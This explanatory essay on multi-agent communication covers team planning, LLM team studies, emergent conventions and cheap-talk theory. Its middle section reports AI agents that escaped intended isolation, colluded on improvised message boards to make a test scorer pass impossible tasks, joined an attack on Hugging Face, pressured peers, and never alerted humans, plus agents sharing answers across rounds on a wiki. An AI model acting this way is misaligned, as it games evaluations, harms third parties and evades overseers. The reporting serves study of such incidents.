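STEAM, an earlier system of Tambe's, sends such a message if τ × C_mt > C_c, where τ is the probability that some teammates will miss the event, C_mt is the cost to the team if they do, and C_c is the cost of the message. If the transport has a 40% chance of missing the radar's destruction and the cost to the team would be 3, STEAM sends the message when its cost is below 1.2. Pynadath and Tambe's rule replaces the fixed numbers with an average over everything that may have happened and may happen next, so the escort can take into account how far the transport still has to fly.

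They varied the penalty for sending the message and the transport's chance of noticing, and measured how much reward each policy lost compared with their rule. On average, always telling the transport, as the joint-intentions theory requires, lost 0.161, never telling it lost 0.160, and STEAM lost 0.063 or 0.083, depending on the value of C_mt. In this example, always telling the transport therefore does no better on average than never telling it, though each policy does well under different conditions.

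Under the best policy, the escort sometimes waited a step after destroying the radar and watched the transport. It sent the message only if the transport kept flying slowly, because speeding up would show that the transport already knew the radar was destroyed. A general search through the possible policies found this one, without anyone programming the escort to infer what the transport knew.

### How hard is it to plan for a team?

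Finding the best policy for a team can be far harder than finding one for a single agent. Pynadath and Tambe show how the difficulty depends on what the agents can observe and whether messages cost anything:

| What the agents observe | No messages, or messages with a cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P-complete | P-complete |
| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP-complete | P-complete |
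| Even together, their observations leave doubt | NEXP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Nobody observes anything | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Computers can solve problems in P in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, here the number of possible states. No method can solve every problem in NEXP in polynomial time. Planning for a single agent that cannot see everything is already PSPACE-complete, so it is probably hard as well.

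Messages help when sending them carries no penalty, because each agent can share everything it observes at every step and the team can plan like one agent with many sensors and bodies. If there is a penalty, planning is as hard in the worst case as it is without communication, because the penalty may be too high for messages to be worth sending.

In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011, dating from 2004) consider what agents should say when their combined observations reveal the whole state and all messages cost the same. Such agents can do no better than exchange their latest observations. For example, two robots trying to meet should send each other their coordinates, and they gain nothing by adding promises or instructions. But if sending one coordinate costs less than sending two, the shorter message may be better.

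This result seems to make most communicative acts unnecessary, but it assumes that the agents worked out their policies together beforehand and can use every observation perfectly. An agent without such a policy may need an instruction. Goldman and Zilberstein also note that other kinds of message may be easier to plan with, even if they lead to a worse outcome.

### Two agents and two bits

An agent that sends a conclusion instead of an observation can leave out information that its team needs. Suppose two agents each see one random bit, 0 or 1, and have to say whether the bits differ. Whichever bit an agent sees, the other is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the agent reports a probability of 0.5 that they differ. Neither agent learns anything from the other's report. If they exchange the bits instead, both know the answer.

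Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give an example of the same problem in which a customer orders one of two types of connector. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Both can honestly and correctly report a 50% chance of a match, but the team learns nothing from these reports.

In other cases, probabilities are enough. Suppose three sensors each detect a fault correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. An inspection that everyone can see, which is right 75% of the time, also indicates a fault. If faulty and working machines were equally likely beforehand, the inspection alone gives odds of 3 to 1. An agent whose sensor also indicates a fault multiplies these by 7/3 and reports odds of 7 to 1. If all three agents report 7 to 1, multiplying their odds gives 343 to 1, which counts the inspection three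 times. Dividing by 3² removes the two extra counts and leaves about 38 to 1, or a 97% chance of a fault. The general rule is

joint odds = (product of the n agents' odds) ÷ (odds from shared evidence)ⁿ⁻¹

It works if the private observations are independent given the true answer and the shared evidence. The two bits break this condition because anyone who knows that they differ can work out one from the other.

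### Can language models exchange what the team needs?

Chu and Shen separate three requirements. The form of the messages must be able to carry the necessary information (sufficiency), the sender must choose the relevant facts (selection), and the receiver must use them correctly (utilisation). They generated artificial tasks from known probabilities, so they could calculate the best possible prediction from all the evidence and compare the models' predictions with it.

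They mainly tested two fairly small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B. Agents either reported probabilities, which a formula combined, or chose facts to send to a final reader. A program copied the chosen facts, so agents could omit facts but not misstate them. In the compatibility task, one agent knew an order's connector, capacity and temperature requirements, and another knew the product's specifications. In the lookup task, one agent knew an error code, and another had a manual with 16 or 64 yes/no entries. The table shows the number of correct answers when agents could deliver at most 64 tokens.

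| Task and method | Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|
| **Compatibility, 60 cases** | | |
| Combine probabilities | 44 | 44 |
| Each agent chooses facts separately | 60 | 60 |
| Agents choose facts in turn | 50 | 53 |
| **Lookup, 100 cases** | | |
| Combine probabilities | 52 | 52 |
| Each agent chooses facts separately | 66 | 69 |
| Fixed rule sends as many entries as fit | 74 | 74 |
| Send the error code first, then reply | 100 | 100 |

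Both models reported exactly the right probabilities in the compatibility task, so their 16 errors came from the form of the messages. In another task, Chu and Shen varied how much information the probabilities left out. For Qwen 27B, the measured loss in nine settings was within 0.020 of the calculated loss. For comparison, always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.693.

Sending the code first helps because the agent with the manual then needs to send only one entry. When both agents could see the code from the start, the fixed rule also got all 100 right. The fixed rule also did as well as asking first when a program compressed the whole manual to fit into the 64 tokens. A question is therefore useful when the sender can't tell what matters and doesn't have room to send everything.

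Selection also went wrong because the models sent less than the token limit allowed. In the lookup task, seven entries would fit, but Qwen 9B sent an average of 2.8 and Qwen 27B an average of 4.9 when they chose without seeing the code. This was partly because the instructions guided them to send at most five. Taking turns hurt results in the compatibility task because the instructions advised the first speaker to send no more than two facts, although it had three relevant ones and room for all of them.

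To test utilisation, Chu and Shen delivered a complete manual of 1,024 entries in compact code. Qwen 27B answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, then all 25 when given eight times as much room for reasoning. The message contained everything it needed both times, so it made the earlier errors in reading the message. Sending the code first also got all 25 right, with far fewer delivered tokens but about eight times as much computation as the first reading of the full manual.

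A third model, Gemma-4-E4B, often failed to follow the procedure. The agent that knew the error code left it out in 32 of 50 exchanges, and the team got 35 answers right, compared with 37 under the fixed rule. The reader answered correctly in all 16 cases where it received both the code and the right entry. These results, from small models on artificial tasks, are weak evidence of how often stronger agents make such mistakes, but the method shows where a team's mistake occurred.

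### Does a team do better than one agent?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team. It tested 260 combinations of model, task collection and arrangement, using nine models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Agents had the same tools and prompts in every arrangement. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent, so each member could take fewer steps.

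The table shows how much the success rates of three kinds of team differed from the single agent's. In the first kind, independent agents sent one another no messages, and the system simply joined their results. In the second, an orchestrating agent directed the work, and in the third, the agents debated as equals.

| Task | Single agent's success | Independent agents | Orchestrator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
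| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Comparing teams that communicate with independent agents separates the effect of communicating from the effect of having more agents. In financial analysis, the independent agents achieved most of the gain without exchanging messages, probably because the work divides easily into parts. In all four tasks, teams that communicated did better than teams that didn't, but in Minecraft they still did much worse than a single agent. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting it. An orchestrated team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory.

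Communication did not always help. On command-line tasks, independent agents did 2% better than one agent, while orchestrated teams did 19% worse. In code repair, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent. For these two collections, Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks per combination, so small differences mean little.

They also report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and orchestrated teams by only 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not wrong results. Teams failed tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as the single agent did.

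Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could solve more than 45% of the tasks. The statistical model behind this threshold explains only about 37% of the variation in performance, so the threshold is rough. Still, if the pattern holds for the much stronger models of late 2026, a single agent will now be better for many tasks where a team used to help.

Agents in larger teams can also use more tokens each. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents developing applications used the fewest tokens each in teams of about eight, though teams of that size don't necessarily produce the best software.

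### Which failures are failures of communication?

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) classifies the ways that teams of agents fail. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the study covered seven systems and more than 200 tasks, and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the study's dataset contains more than 1,600 annotated records of agents at work.

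| Group | Approximate share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | 42% | Nobody defined an agent's role clearly |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | Agents worked from conflicting assumptions |
| Checking and stopping | 21% | The wrong agent ended the task too early |

Only the middle group consists mainly of communication failures between agents. An unclear role is also a communication failure, but between the designer and the agent. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an earlier version of the study, in which better role definitions and orchestration did not solve the problems. Clearer instructions from designers are therefore unlikely to be enough.

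*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed discussions in fields including medicine, coding and finance. Most problems lay in how agents corrected mistakes and reached agreement, not in isolated mistakes in the first round. Many appeared just after the agents first saw one another's answers. Sometimes one agent had the right answer and the others ignored it, which in Chu and Shen's terms is a failure of utilisation, because the necessary information had reached them. Because the study included only failed discussions, it cannot show how often discussion corrects a team's mistake.

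Comparing a team with a single agent that has all the team's information can show whether communication is at fault. Chu and Shen cite HiddenBench, a test that divides the relevant facts among several agents. Across 15 models, teams answered 30.1% of the questions correctly, while a single agent with all the facts answered 80.7%. Most of the teams' errors therefore came from failing to combine and use the facts. Better communication would probably not have prevented the errors that the fully informed agent also made.

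Under this test, much of the trouble in Minecraft would also be attributed to the mistake of dividing the job among the agents, rather than to their communication. The agents could all see the inventory and look up a recipe in one step, so they had little to tell one another.

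## What conventions do agents create when left to talk among themselves?

The agents in these team experiments already shared a language, and researchers had told them how to exchange messages. Agents can also settle on signals and labels that nobody gave them. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis showed how a signal can gain meaning this way without an earlier agreement, which would itself require a language.

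### How a knock comes to mean "locked"

Suppose an agent upstairs can see whether a storeroom is locked, and a clerk downstairs has to decide whether to bring up the key. The agent can knock on the floor once or twice. Each of them gets 1 point if the clerk brings the key when the door is locked or leaves it behind when the door is unlocked, and 0 otherwise. If the door is locked half the time, their average scores are:

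| Agent's rule | Clerk brings the key after one knock only | Clerk brings the key after two knocks only | Clerk ignores the knocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One knock if locked, two if unlocked | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Two knocks if locked, one if unlocked | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Same number of knocks every time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Lewis called the two perfect combinations signalling systems. In one, a single knock means that the door is locked, and in the other it means that the door is unlocked, but neither system is better. A knock has its meaning only because the agent and the clerk each follow their half of the system and expect the other to do the same. The game also doesn't separate informing from requesting, since "The door is locked" and "Bring the key" would have the same effect on the clerk.

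The players can arrive at a signalling system by trial and error, without reasoning about it. In a simple model, each player has a bag of tickets for every situation it can face, starting with one ticket for each option. It draws a ticket, does what the ticket says, and adds another of the same kind if the round goes well. A few lucky rounds make one pairing of knocks and responses more likely, and further successes then reinforce it. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in 2009 that such learners end up in one of the two signalling systems with probability 1 if both states are equally common. But if the door is unlocked nine times out of ten, a clerk scores 0.9 by ignoring the knocks and never bringing the key, and learners can get stuck in that behaviour.

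### Is anyone listening?

In the 2010s, researchers played similar games with neural networks. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2017) showed one network two photographs, told it which was the target, and let it send a symbol to a second network, which had to pick the target. The networks learned to succeed nearly every time. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) then found that networks trained in such a game could also succeed when random noise replaced the photographs, so the symbols didn't have to stand for anything like "dog" or "boat".

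In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed testing any learned signal for whether it depends on what the sender saw or is about to do, and whether it changes what the receiver does. If an agent knocks whenever it needs a key, but the clerk brings the key whether or not the agent knocks, the knock passes only the first test.

Lowe and colleagues studied neural agents playing small games with random payoffs. The agents' messages were related to their own next moves, but the receivers made little use of them. Each agent used one network to produce both its message and its move, so the two could become related even if the receiver ignored the message. To test whether a receiver uses a message, a researcher has to change the message, keep everything else the same, and see whether the receiver acts differently.

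Language-model agents start with a large advantage over these networks because they already share human languages. If one of them writes HOLD, the others don't need hundreds of rounds to learn roughly what the message means.

### The July 2026 message board

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the case and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation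 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible (its creators estimate 30–40%). Many of the agents on the board had such tasks and were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

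The agents wrote each message as one line without spaces. The first read:

`zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`

HELP is a label for the kind of message, PHASEONE is the sender's name, and ARV010841 identifies its task. The rest describes the problem and asks for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR sorted the board's messages mainly by their opening labels:

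| Category | Typical labels | Messages, 7–13 July | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and ideas | ANSWER, INFO, IDEA, THANKS | 37,386 | 53% |
| Questions and requests | ASK, HELP, REQ | 19,261 | 27% |
| Results and offers | RESULT, DONE, OFFER | 6,716 | 10% |
| Coordination | HOLD, VETO, CLAIM, GO | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | Various | 3,115 | 4% |

The agents also sent at least 5,161 files, most of them split across hundreds of entries.

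These figures count labels, which don't always match what a message was meant to do. One agent assigned another a job in a message that began with R, for "reply", so METR's rules would count this order as information. Apologies and thanks also count as information. The 5% for coordination therefore probably understates how often agents told each other what to do. Unlike FIPA's performatives, the labels had not been defined in advance, so readers had to work out the purpose of each message from its wording and context.

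Some messages created commitments. A newcomer who asked for another agent's notes promised to give credit and to collaborate. Another agent asked a colleague to keep a process running for it and offered to do the same in return. The colleague replied that its half of the bargain was now active. But such trades were rare, and agents mostly gave information away.

### Reply addresses and mailboxes

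Agents often ended their questions on the board with a label for the reply. For example, agent 9180 asked LIBRAW42535 for help and told it to begin its reply with "zzANSWER9180". LIBRAW42535 did so, explaining that it didn't have what 9180 wanted but could review 9180's work if 9180 sent certain details. 9180 could then find the answer by searching for the label, much as the "reply-with" field of a FIPA message lets a program match replies to questions. METR counted 24,778 messages aimed at a particular agent and thinks the true number is much higher.

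By the evening of 9 July, the list of messages had grown to 14 megabytes, which made it hard to read. One agent created a mailbox, a separate place for messages addressed to it, and announced this on the board, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, an agent called 23619E created its own inbox, apparently without having seen the first mailbox, and asked others to put their replies there. A few minutes later, it tried to reply to a colleague, 23619B, through an inbox that 23619B had never made.

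After another five hours, 23619B wrote to 23619E's inbox, and by 11 July it had its own. Other agents adopted the idea. One looked inside a mailbox that was seven minutes old, reasoned that having one would shorten its own list of messages, and created an inbox that later received 124 entries.

The first mailbox was as well designed as the later ones, but a mailbox, like a knock in Lewis's game, is useful only if somebody responds to it. An agent could work out an advantage of mailboxes before anyone had tried one, which is not true of knocks. This may be why two agents invented mailboxes independently and a third needed only one example to copy.

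### HOLD and VETO

The agents used HOLD to ask others to pause and VETO to forbid a proposed step. In Searle's terms, a veto needs an institution to give it authority. The board had no such institution, so a veto stopped another agent only if that agent chose to respect it.

In one successful case, a team had agreed that only agent B would write to a shared file. The file disappeared and B didn't respond. Agent D had a copy but wondered whether breaking the rule was worse than leaving the file missing. It looked up how a colleague had handled a similar emergency, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no one vetoed it. B later returned, thanked D for taking over, and said it would hold off writing and keep watch.

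In another case, an agent announced a riskier plan, said it would go ahead unless somebody vetoed it, and went ahead after about 40 seconds without a reply. Both agents treated silence as consent, but silence is evidence of consent only if the others have had time to read the message and object. D's countdown followed a precedent that its team could look up, whereas few agents could have seen this announcement before its deadline.

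Agents sometimes ignored a HOLD altogether. One complained that somebody had overwritten its shared work despite the HOLD it had issued.

### Signing messages

Any agent could post under any name. On the morning of 13 July, one admitted that it had confused two names, posted as another agent, and set off an action that agent had not wanted. Soon afterwards, an agent called CDA23 announced that future GO messages, which authorised others to act, would need a digital signature.

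An agent signs each message with a secret key and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signature. Nineteen agents published such keys in less than two and a half hours, and they signed 429 messages by the end of the day. The signatures couldn't prove who an agent was, only that later messages came from whoever had first claimed the name. They also worked only if readers checked them. Some did, but at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without verifying it.

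### Did the messages change what agents did?

The board's messages often passed the first part of Lowe and colleagues' test, because they depended on what the sender had found. When one agent posted a guess about how the tasks worked, another tested it and reported that it was right. Agents also reported bad news. One that had lost access to a system told the others that this line of work could not continue, as joint-intentions theory would require of a team member.

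Other messages did not depend on the events they were meant to report. Several agents set up automatic alerts to show when the scorer ran, then set them off by accident and had to apologise. Another agent noticed two waves of restarts in the agents' computing environments and predicted a third after a similar interval. Nothing it relied on could have told it when the next restarts were due, but it persuaded other agents to speed up their plans before the predicted time passed without any restarts.

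The second part of the test is harder to apply because nobody replayed the incident with different messages. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face, over 90% quickly joined the attack. Participation rose rapidly from about 20% once an agent had confirmed an early breakthrough, which suggests that the agents were responding to the news. But OpenAI selected most of the transcripts it gave METR by searching for agents that had used the board, so METR couldn't compare these agents with similar ones that never saw the messages.

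One agent, PHASEONE[big] (METR removed part of the name), sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents who accepted them often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 runs, METR found that 9 had received assignments that came from PHASEONE[big], directly or through others, though this doesn't show that they carried them out. Because the sample was small, the true share of runs that received them could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

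An experiment that let agents communicate gives clearer evidence that such instructions can work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave groups of agents a shared forum but no roles, and logged every solution they submitted. In one five-agent run, an agent took charge and told a teammate to hold. The teammate acknowledged this, and its submissions fell from 9.1 to 4.0 every 20 minutes, then rose to 8.3 after the hold. The run finished fourth of ten. Leaders like this were rare, with one agent giving most of the instructions throughout in only 5 of 707 runs with the main model.

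### Asking others to risk their own tasks

PHASEONE[big] also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little computing budget left and asked them to try experiments that might ruin their own tasks. One agent, KAM1196A, agreed to an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. A recruiter told it to "honor commit", arguing that it had already lost its chance of a good score, whereas the result could save hundreds of others. KAM1196A was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget but decided that fairness required it to go ahead. METR did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

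Here the recruiter used a promise as Singh's theory of commitments describes. Other agents could hold KAM1196A to its earlier message, whatever it now wanted. This worked even though nobody on the board could enforce a promise.

A promise could also make silence informative. An agent called 53927 said it would try a risky test and report the result, but no report came. Within ten minutes, other agents were warning everyone not to repeat the test. If 53927 hadn't promised a report, they would have had much less reason to think anything had gone wrong.

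Agents didn't always put the group first. One agent proposed a risky experiment that several others then tried. When its turn came, it estimated that the experiment had more than a 10% chance of spoiling its own result and would probably teach the group little, so it called off its run.

### Why agents joined, and why a few refused

METR had an AI system look for stated motives in the records of 100 agents who joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several. The system found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. METR didn't have time to check these labels closely. If they are roughly right, news that the attack might be useful brought in more agents than orders did. (Whether an agent's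 stated reasons are its real ones is a separate problem.)

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back. One called it malicious and decided to stay out. Another asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. A different agent vetoed the email as unwanted contact with a real person, and the first agent obeyed. More often, agents raised an objection and then went ahead. One reasoned that the attack was out of scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it."

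METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did so. Some took their concerns to the board instead and treated it as a reasonable authority. The board's conventions helped agents work together, but only other agents could issue a veto, and most of them had joined the attack.

### Copying on a wiki

*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd et al., September 2026) reports about 18,000 posts that agents had made earlier that year, mostly on a little-used German wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and were answering timed questions that required looking things up online. They received the questions in rounds, so an agent that had reached round four could leave its questions and answers for one still in round two. The investigators think this was a different group of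 agents from the one that attacked Hugging Face. The case shows that agents may set up a message board even when their assigned task is harmless.

The wiki-editing agents in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) developed their own vocabulary. A search of the wiki's records for ordinary words such as "message", "reply" and "contact" matched only 33 edits. The agents instead wrote about a "relay" and the next "cohort", labelled the rounds R1 to R5, and signed their names. Adding these terms to the search raised the total to 4,320 edits, or 31.6% of all edits.

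The wiki's records are useful for studying how such habits spread, because they show which text was on the page when each agent wrote. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, examined 17 cases in which agents could write the same thing in two ways, such as "R4" or "#4" for round four. They described an agent's choice between forms A and B with this formula:

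P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ

Here ρ is the share of form A among the examples an agent sees, and μ_A and μ_B are how often it writes A or B regardless of those examples. If μ_A and μ_B were both zero, the agent would copy each form in proportion to its share of the examples.

For terms coined on the wiki, μ_A and μ_B added up to only 0.09 on average, so an agent's choice depended almost entirely on the page. For habits such as capital letters and number formats, they added up to 0.28. An agent that saw only "confirmed" still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time.

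When one form was more common on the page and another was more common in recent edits elsewhere on the wiki, newcomers used the page's form 72% of the time. As a result, each page was fairly consistent, but pages differed from one another. The agents chose usernames in a similar way. They built 1,201 usernames from only 256 pieces, such as "Helper" and "Scout". A simulation in which newcomers copied 93% of their pieces from recent names reproduced how common each piece was.

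De Marzo and colleagues could see what was visible to each agent, but not what it actually read. They also warn that this kind of copying is dangerous because whoever writes on a page first can set a convention for later agents, even without access to the models.

### Where did the conventions come from?

One explanation is that the agents were copies of the same model, or similar ones, working on similar tasks. The same ideas would then occur to many of them, and each could easily guess what another meant. METR observed that agents often understood messages that seemed to give too little context, and suggested this similarity as a possible reason. It could also explain why agents invented the mailbox separately.

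Copies of one model can write differently in different places, as they did from page to page on the wiki, and their similarity doesn't explain this. The July agents had also used a smaller message board about five hours before the main one. The messages METR quotes from it have hyphens between words, whereas those on the main board have underscores. The two systems may have favoured different punctuation, but the difference could also have arisen if newcomers copied whoever had written first.

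Different models can also arrive at the same conventions. Wang and colleagues gave their forum to two models from different developers, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Both marked their posts with short tags in capitals, and they shared seven of their ten most common tags. Three of these, WIN, NEW and FAIL, appeared in the instructions, so only the other four are evidence that the models converged on their own.

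Training could also explain why the agents helped each other so readily, even if no training example contained a mailbox. A researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but METR did not investigate this.

Training might also have taught agents to use particular places or labels. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, suggests reinforcement learning could have taught later agents which wiki to use, but says OpenAI has not confirmed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that the wiki explains the "zz" at the start of the July messages.

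That link is uncertain. On the wiki, a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, so an agent put "ZZZ" in front of a backup page's name to make it survive longer. On the July board, messages were listed in reverse alphabetical order, so "zz" put them at the top. METR adds that the agent who started the board may have got the idea from an existing entry that happened to begin with "zz".

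The third explanation is that the agents imitated human teamwork. Owners, deadlines, vetoes, countdowns and apologies for false alarms all appear in the human writing that developers train language models on. This explains why the labels were readable from the start, and why two unrelated models would choose similar ones. But human writing contains far more habits than agents adopted on any one board, so something else must determine which ones they use.

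The conventions agents create depend partly on what the task requires. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, each agent could submit only one solution every two minutes, so two agents trying the same one would waste time. In 86% of the teams on that task, agents began to announce which solution they would try next. On one other task 40% of teams did this, and on the rest at most 20% did, although the model and its training were the same. Once one agent on the first task began making these announcements, 88% of its teammates did too. The announcements were not always reliable. In two runs where the researchers could check them, about a third named a solution that a teammate had tried minutes before.

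Small informal trials add little to this. In *The agents, they just want to talk*, a blogger called snats gave five GPT-5.6 agents a shared folder and told them to write observations, questions and useful updates there. They soon left each other notes, but this doesn't show that they would do so unprompted.

The three explanations are compatible. Human writing probably supplied most of the possible conventions, training and similarity made some of them more likely to occur to the agents, and copying spread whichever ones appeared first and proved useful. To measure how much each contributes, researchers could set up boards that differ only in their opening message, one using HOLD and another a made-up word with the same meaning, and test each board first with agents from one developer and then with agents from several. If copying matters most, agents should adopt the made-up word on the board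 where they find it. If they replace it with HOLD, habits from training or human writing are probably stronger.

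## Why believe an agent whose interests differ from yours?

The agents on the July message board were mostly solving the same problem, so few would have gained by misleading the others. A hospital buying locks is in a weaker position if the supplier's sales agent inspects its doors, recommends how many locks to replace, and earns more if the hospital replaces more. The agent's recommendation is cheap talk, meaning a message that is free to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. The hospital has no obvious reason to pay attention to it.

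Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, answer that a message that takes no effort to send can still have consequences for the speaker, because the listener acts on it. They imagine a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer with one demanding job and one easy job. If high ability would leave Sally bored in the easy job and low ability would leave her overwhelmed in the demanding one, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, she will always claim high ability, and the employer will learn nothing from the claim. The sales agent is in between, because it wants to sell extra locks, but not so many that the hospital complains.

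### How much a biased adviser can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed this middle case. Let t be the share of the hospital's doors that need new locks. The agent knows t, while the hospital thinks every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The hospital hears the agent's message and chooses a share y to replace. In the simplest version of the model, each side's loss is a squared distance:

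Hospital's loss = (y − t)²

Agent's loss = (y − t − b)²

The number b is the agent's bias, and both sides know it. If b is 1/20, the agent always wants the hospital to replace five percentage points more than it needs to.

The hospital cannot trust an exact figure, because if it did, the agent would add five points. If the hospital subtracted five points, the agent would add ten, and so on. Vague messages avoid this problem by making small exaggerations impossible. If the agent can say only "few", "some" or "most", exaggerating by one category may make the hospital replace more locks than even the agent wants.

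For this to work, each category must be 4b longer than the one below it. When the hospital hears a category, it replaces the share at the category's midpoint, which is its best estimate of t. If t is on the boundary between two categories, the agent must be indifferent between them, so its ideal outcome, t + b, must be halfway between their midpoints. If the lower category has length p and the upper has length q, the midpoints are t − p/2 and t + q/2, which average t + (q − p)/4. This equals t + b only if q − p = 4b.

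With a bias of 1/20, each category is 1/5 longer than the last. If the shortest of three has length L, then L + (L + 1/5) + (L + 2/5) = 1, which gives L = 2/15. The boundaries are at 2/15 and 7/15.

| Message | Doors that need new locks | Doors the hospital replaces |
|---|---|---|
| "Few" | 0 to 2/15 (13.3%) | 6.7% |
| "Some" | 2/15 to 7/15 (46.7%) | 30% |
| "Most" | 7/15 to 1 | 73.3% |

Suppose 10% of the doors need locks, but the agent would like the hospital to replace 15%. The hospital will replace 6.7% if the agent says "few" and 30% if it says "some", so the truthful message, "few", gets the agent closer to what it wants.

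A fourth category is impossible, because the added lengths alone would total 1/5 + 2/5 + 3/5, which is more than 1. Even two categories require 4b to be less than 1, so an agent with a bias of 1/4 or more cannot convey anything. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture gives the general condition that k categories are possible only if b is less than 1/(2k(k − 1)).

With three categories, the hospital's average loss is 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it learns nothing. The agent's average loss falls by the same amount. Both would do better if the agent could report t exactly and be believed, but the hospital can't trust an exact report because the agent would be tempted to exaggerate.

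The model also has an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone) in which messages convey no information. If the hospital ignores every message, the agent has no reason to choose its words carefully, and if the words are random, the hospital is right to ignore them. This "babbling" equilibrium exists in every cheap-talk game, even when both sides want the same thing. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd when interests are aligned, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. The three categories are therefore the most the agent can convey in equilibrium, and the theory does not guarantee that it will convey that much.

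An agent that cares only about making a sale can still be credible on some subjects. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller knows how much each of two products is worth to a buyer, who will buy at most one. The seller can credibly say which is better because it earns the same from either, but the buyer shouldn't believe a claim that both are excellent. Hearing which product is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. The advice would lose its credibility if one product paid the seller a higher commission.

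### Committing to a test in advance

A sender can persuade more effectively by committing to how it will produce information before it knows what the information will be. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge always acquits without evidence and convicts 30% of the time with conclusive evidence.

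The prosecutor can do better with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 innocent, so the test incriminates 30 of each. The probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty is

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5

That is just enough for the judge to convict, because Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an undecided judge does what the prosecutor wants. The judge convicts 60 defendants while knowing that only 30 are guilty. If the test incriminated any more innocent people, an incriminated defendant would more likely be innocent than guilty, and the judge would acquit everyone.

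The judge understands all of this and is not deceived, but the test doesn't help the judge. Acquitting everyone gives 70 correct verdicts out of 100. With the test, the judge correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, which is also 70.

The result depends on the prosecutor having to report whatever the test finds. A prosecutor who could alter the findings would call all 100 defendants incriminated, and a judge who expected this would ignore the report. The judge must also know how the test works. A sales agent cannot get the same credibility by announcing that it follows a fair rule, because it could announce this whether or not it follows the rule. The supplier could instead have an outside laboratory run a fixed test on its locks and publish every result. The hospital should still find out how many bad locks pass.

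### Evidence, costs and reputations

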